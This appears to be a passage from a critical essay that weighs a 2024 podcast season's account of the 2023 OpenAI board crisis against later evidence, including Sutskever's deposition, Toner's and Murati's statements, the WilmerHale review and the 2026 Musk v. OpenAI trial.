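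Hoffman recalls that at a staff meeting in 2019, Altman asked him in front of everyone what he would do if Altman was not doing his job. Hoffman said he would help, but Altman kept pressing until Hoffman said he would fire him. Yet Hoffman thinks the directors handled the real dismissal badly. He says three of the four had little board experience, and that a competent board would have invited Brockman and listened to his objections. Huet replies that a few of them had served on other boards. When she asked Hoffman to clarify, he said he had meant the boards of fast-growing technology companies.

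Part 5 also leaves out much that was already public. In March 2024 The New York Times reported that Murati had written Altman a private memo questioning his leadership and taken her concerns to the board. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024) summarized the report and added her reply. Murati said that the directors had asked her for feedback, that she had told them what she had already told Altman, and that she had fought his dismissal "aggressively". Huet mentions her only as interim chief executive.

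The omissions from Toner's account are harder to understand, because Huet plays clips from the same interview. In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), released on May 28, Toner said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She said Altman had not told them that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. She also said that in October 2023 two executives had complained to the board of a toxic atmosphere and "psychological abuse", and had sent screenshots as evidence.

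Bloomberg's newsroom covered the interview that day, with help from Metz. Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024) included the Twitter story, the fund and the safety procedures, none of which is in Part 5.

Toner also told the interviewer that the press had greatly exaggerated the importance of her paper. She said the directors were already talking seriously about dismissing Altman by the time he tried to remove her. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she said that a starting point had been Sutskever's decision to confide his concerns to her. Huet says the paper was only part of the story, but by opening with it she makes it look more important than it was.

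Part 5 also covers the outside review that OpenAI commissioned too briefly. Metz says it essentially cleared Altman of wrongdoing, but the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024 is less favorable to him. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that the directors' public statement, which complained about his candor, accurately described their reasons. It also found that they had acted within their authority, although his conduct "did not mandate removal". WilmerHale faulted them for moving quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. OpenAI released only the summary, so outsiders cannot check how the firm reached these findings.

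### Sutskever's memo and Murati's screenshots

Later accounts described the evidence the directors had, the most obvious omission from Part 5. In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal published an article by its reporter Keach Hagey, drawn from *The Optimist*, her biography of Altman. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary that appears to be based on Hagey's reporting, Murati, Toner and Sutskever started documenting Altman's actions before his dismissal.

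Sutskever described these documents under oath on October 1, 2025, in a deposition for Musk's case. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he wrote a 52-page memo for D'Angelo, Toner and the fourth director who voted for dismissal, Tasha McCauley. He thought D'Angelo had most likely asked for it. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak, and he kept the discussions from Altman, who he believed would "find a way to make them disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

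Sutskever's testimony confirms Huet's account of a secret plan with him at its center. It also helps explain why he turned on Altman, which Ghaffary says was still an open question in 2024. Sutskever said he had been considering the removal for at least a year and waiting until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". Huet suggests that he then changed sides because the staff's support for Altman swayed him or he saw that his own position was weak. At the trial, he gave another reason, that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

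The season's largest gap is Murati's role. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) quotes Sutskever's testimony that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time". Yet Murati was the first to sign the staff letter demanding Altman's return, according to The Verge Today (2026), and Toner testified that Murati did not seem to understand how pivotal her role was. Murati may have wanted the directors to know about Altman's conduct without wanting them to fire him, or at least not in the way they did. But if Sutskever is right, she did much more than answer a request for feedback, which is how she described her part in 2024.

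The deposition also exposed weaknesses in the case against Altman. Sutskever had written that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyer, he said he had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. He never asked Lightcap about it. He had not spoken to several other people named in the memo either, explaining that "it didn't occur to me", and he did not know whether the directors had interviewed the people he suggested. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". His memo is therefore weak evidence for Huet's claim in Part 2 that Graham lost confidence in Altman.

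Sutskever's testimony helps Altman's side on two points. He said the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced, which is close to Hoffman's complaint and makes Huet's objection to it look weaker. He also said he had found Toner's paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and had at one point supported removing her. Part 5 does not mention this. Altman may still have misrepresented another director's view, as Bloomberg's source said, but at least some of the support for removing Toner was real.

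Sutskever also described a proposal, made on the weekend after the dismissal, for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would run the combined company. He did not know which side had suggested it. He was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. The talks quickly ended over practical obstacles. Huet says only that the board was looking for a new chief executive that weekend. Listeners might have judged the staff revolt differently if they had known that the directors had considered putting a rival's leaders in charge of OpenAI.

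The lawyers also asked Sutskever about Hagey's reporting. He had not spoken to her, but he agreed with her statement that he had been waiting for the board's makeup to change. He corrected her statement that he had expected employees to cheer the dismissal, saying he had expected them not to feel strongly either way. The correction is small, but it is a reason for caution about any account of what he was thinking that week, including Huet's.

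### How much safety had to do with it

Huet says the directors had begun to see Altman as a threat to OpenAI's mission, and that Sutskever may have acted because of his beliefs about AI safety. She mentions no particular safety incident, but the accounts from 2025 include several. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI was preparing to release. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not mention the test to the directors.

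Karen Hao, a journalist who has covered OpenAI for years, put more weight on safety in her book *Empire of AI*. Her Atlantic article, adapted from the book, draws on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. According to Slashdot's summary, *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, Altman seemed to be trying to bypass safety processes to save time, and Sutskever told three directors that he did not think Altman "should have the finger on the button for AGI". Fortune (2025), citing extracts of the book, reported that ChatGPT had set off a rush for funding that Sutskever could no longer control. Neither he nor OpenAI responded to Fortune's request for comment.

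Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chair after the crisis, had already answered this criticism when he responded to Toner's interview. He cited WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. That finding and Toner's account can both be true. She said the directors could not rely on what Altman told them about several subjects, including safety checks, and they could object to being misinformed without thinking any product was dangerous.

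At the trial, Sutskever said the way Altman behaved was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted building AGI safely among such goals, according to a Reuters report carried by 97.9 WEVE. This supports Huet's guess about his beliefs, though he was speaking two and a half years after the board crisis.

In one of the safety examples in his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about a Deployment Safety Board review for GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. In his deposition, Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed it. He had relied on Murati for this accusation as well.

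### The New Yorker, the trial and Altman's replies

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word investigation in The New Yorker, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" They discussed it with a law professor in the podcast interview *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). Huet had asked almost the same question two years earlier, but Farrow and Marantz drew on internal documents.

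These included memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), a short news report, describes the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", which some directors took as proof that Altman could not be trusted with his role. Amodei's memos support Huet's guess in Part 3 that his departure reflected a lack of trust in Altman, though Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors.

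The AI critic Gary Marcus had been making the same case since at least 2024, and in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* he welcomed the article for making it "significantly more strongly". Altman responded with a blog post, according to AI Directory.

Altman gave a fuller answer in court the next month. By then the jury had heard recorded testimony from Murati, who said Altman had at times deceived her and others. Her concern was that he was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). On May 12 Altman rejected the portrayal of him as dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He also criticized how the board had removed him and said there had been misunderstandings. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said,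 according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. In Part 5, his side's only direct answer to the charge of misleading directors is the spokesperson's remark that Altman remembered the conversations differently.

Musk lost the case on May 18. The nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, Fortune (2026) noted. The verdict also did not settle whether Altman had misled his directors in 2023, so it does not count for or against Huet's portrait of him.

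### How much the agreement is worth

By the summer of 2026, the charge that Altman told different people different things had appeared in two books, a long magazine investigation and a trial record. Much of this apparent confirmation of Huet's reporting comes from the same few people. Murati gave Sutskever screenshots, Sutskever put them in a memo, and the directors relied on what the two executives had told them. Journalists then reported the directors' reasons and the contents of the memo. *The OpenAI Files*, an online collection that two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published in June 2025, is largely a compilation of existing reporting and documents. It is useful for finding the evidence but is not independent confirmation of it.

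Testimony about things a witness saw directly is worth more. Murati swore that Altman had been deceptive with her personally. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever runs a competing company, so he was not disinterested, but he also had some reason to protect OpenAI. He still had a financial interest in it, which had grown since he left, and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He stood by his account even though doing so could have cost him money.

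Published summaries and news coverage of the later accounts do not mention Huet's season, and there is no sign that it shaped them. But they are not wholly independent checks on it, because her account of the crisis, like theirs, relies on Toner and on anonymous sources close to the events.

The SABEW judges wrote that listeners come away understanding what turned the board against Altman. Listeners do learn the main reason, that the directors no longer believed what he told them, and later testimony supports it. They do not learn about the executives who came forward or the screenshots, although Toner had described both in public a month before Part 5 came out. They also could not have known in 2024 how much of Sutskever's memo was second-hand. Near the end, Huet herself says that "we may never know exactly" what the directors meant when they said Altman had not been candid.
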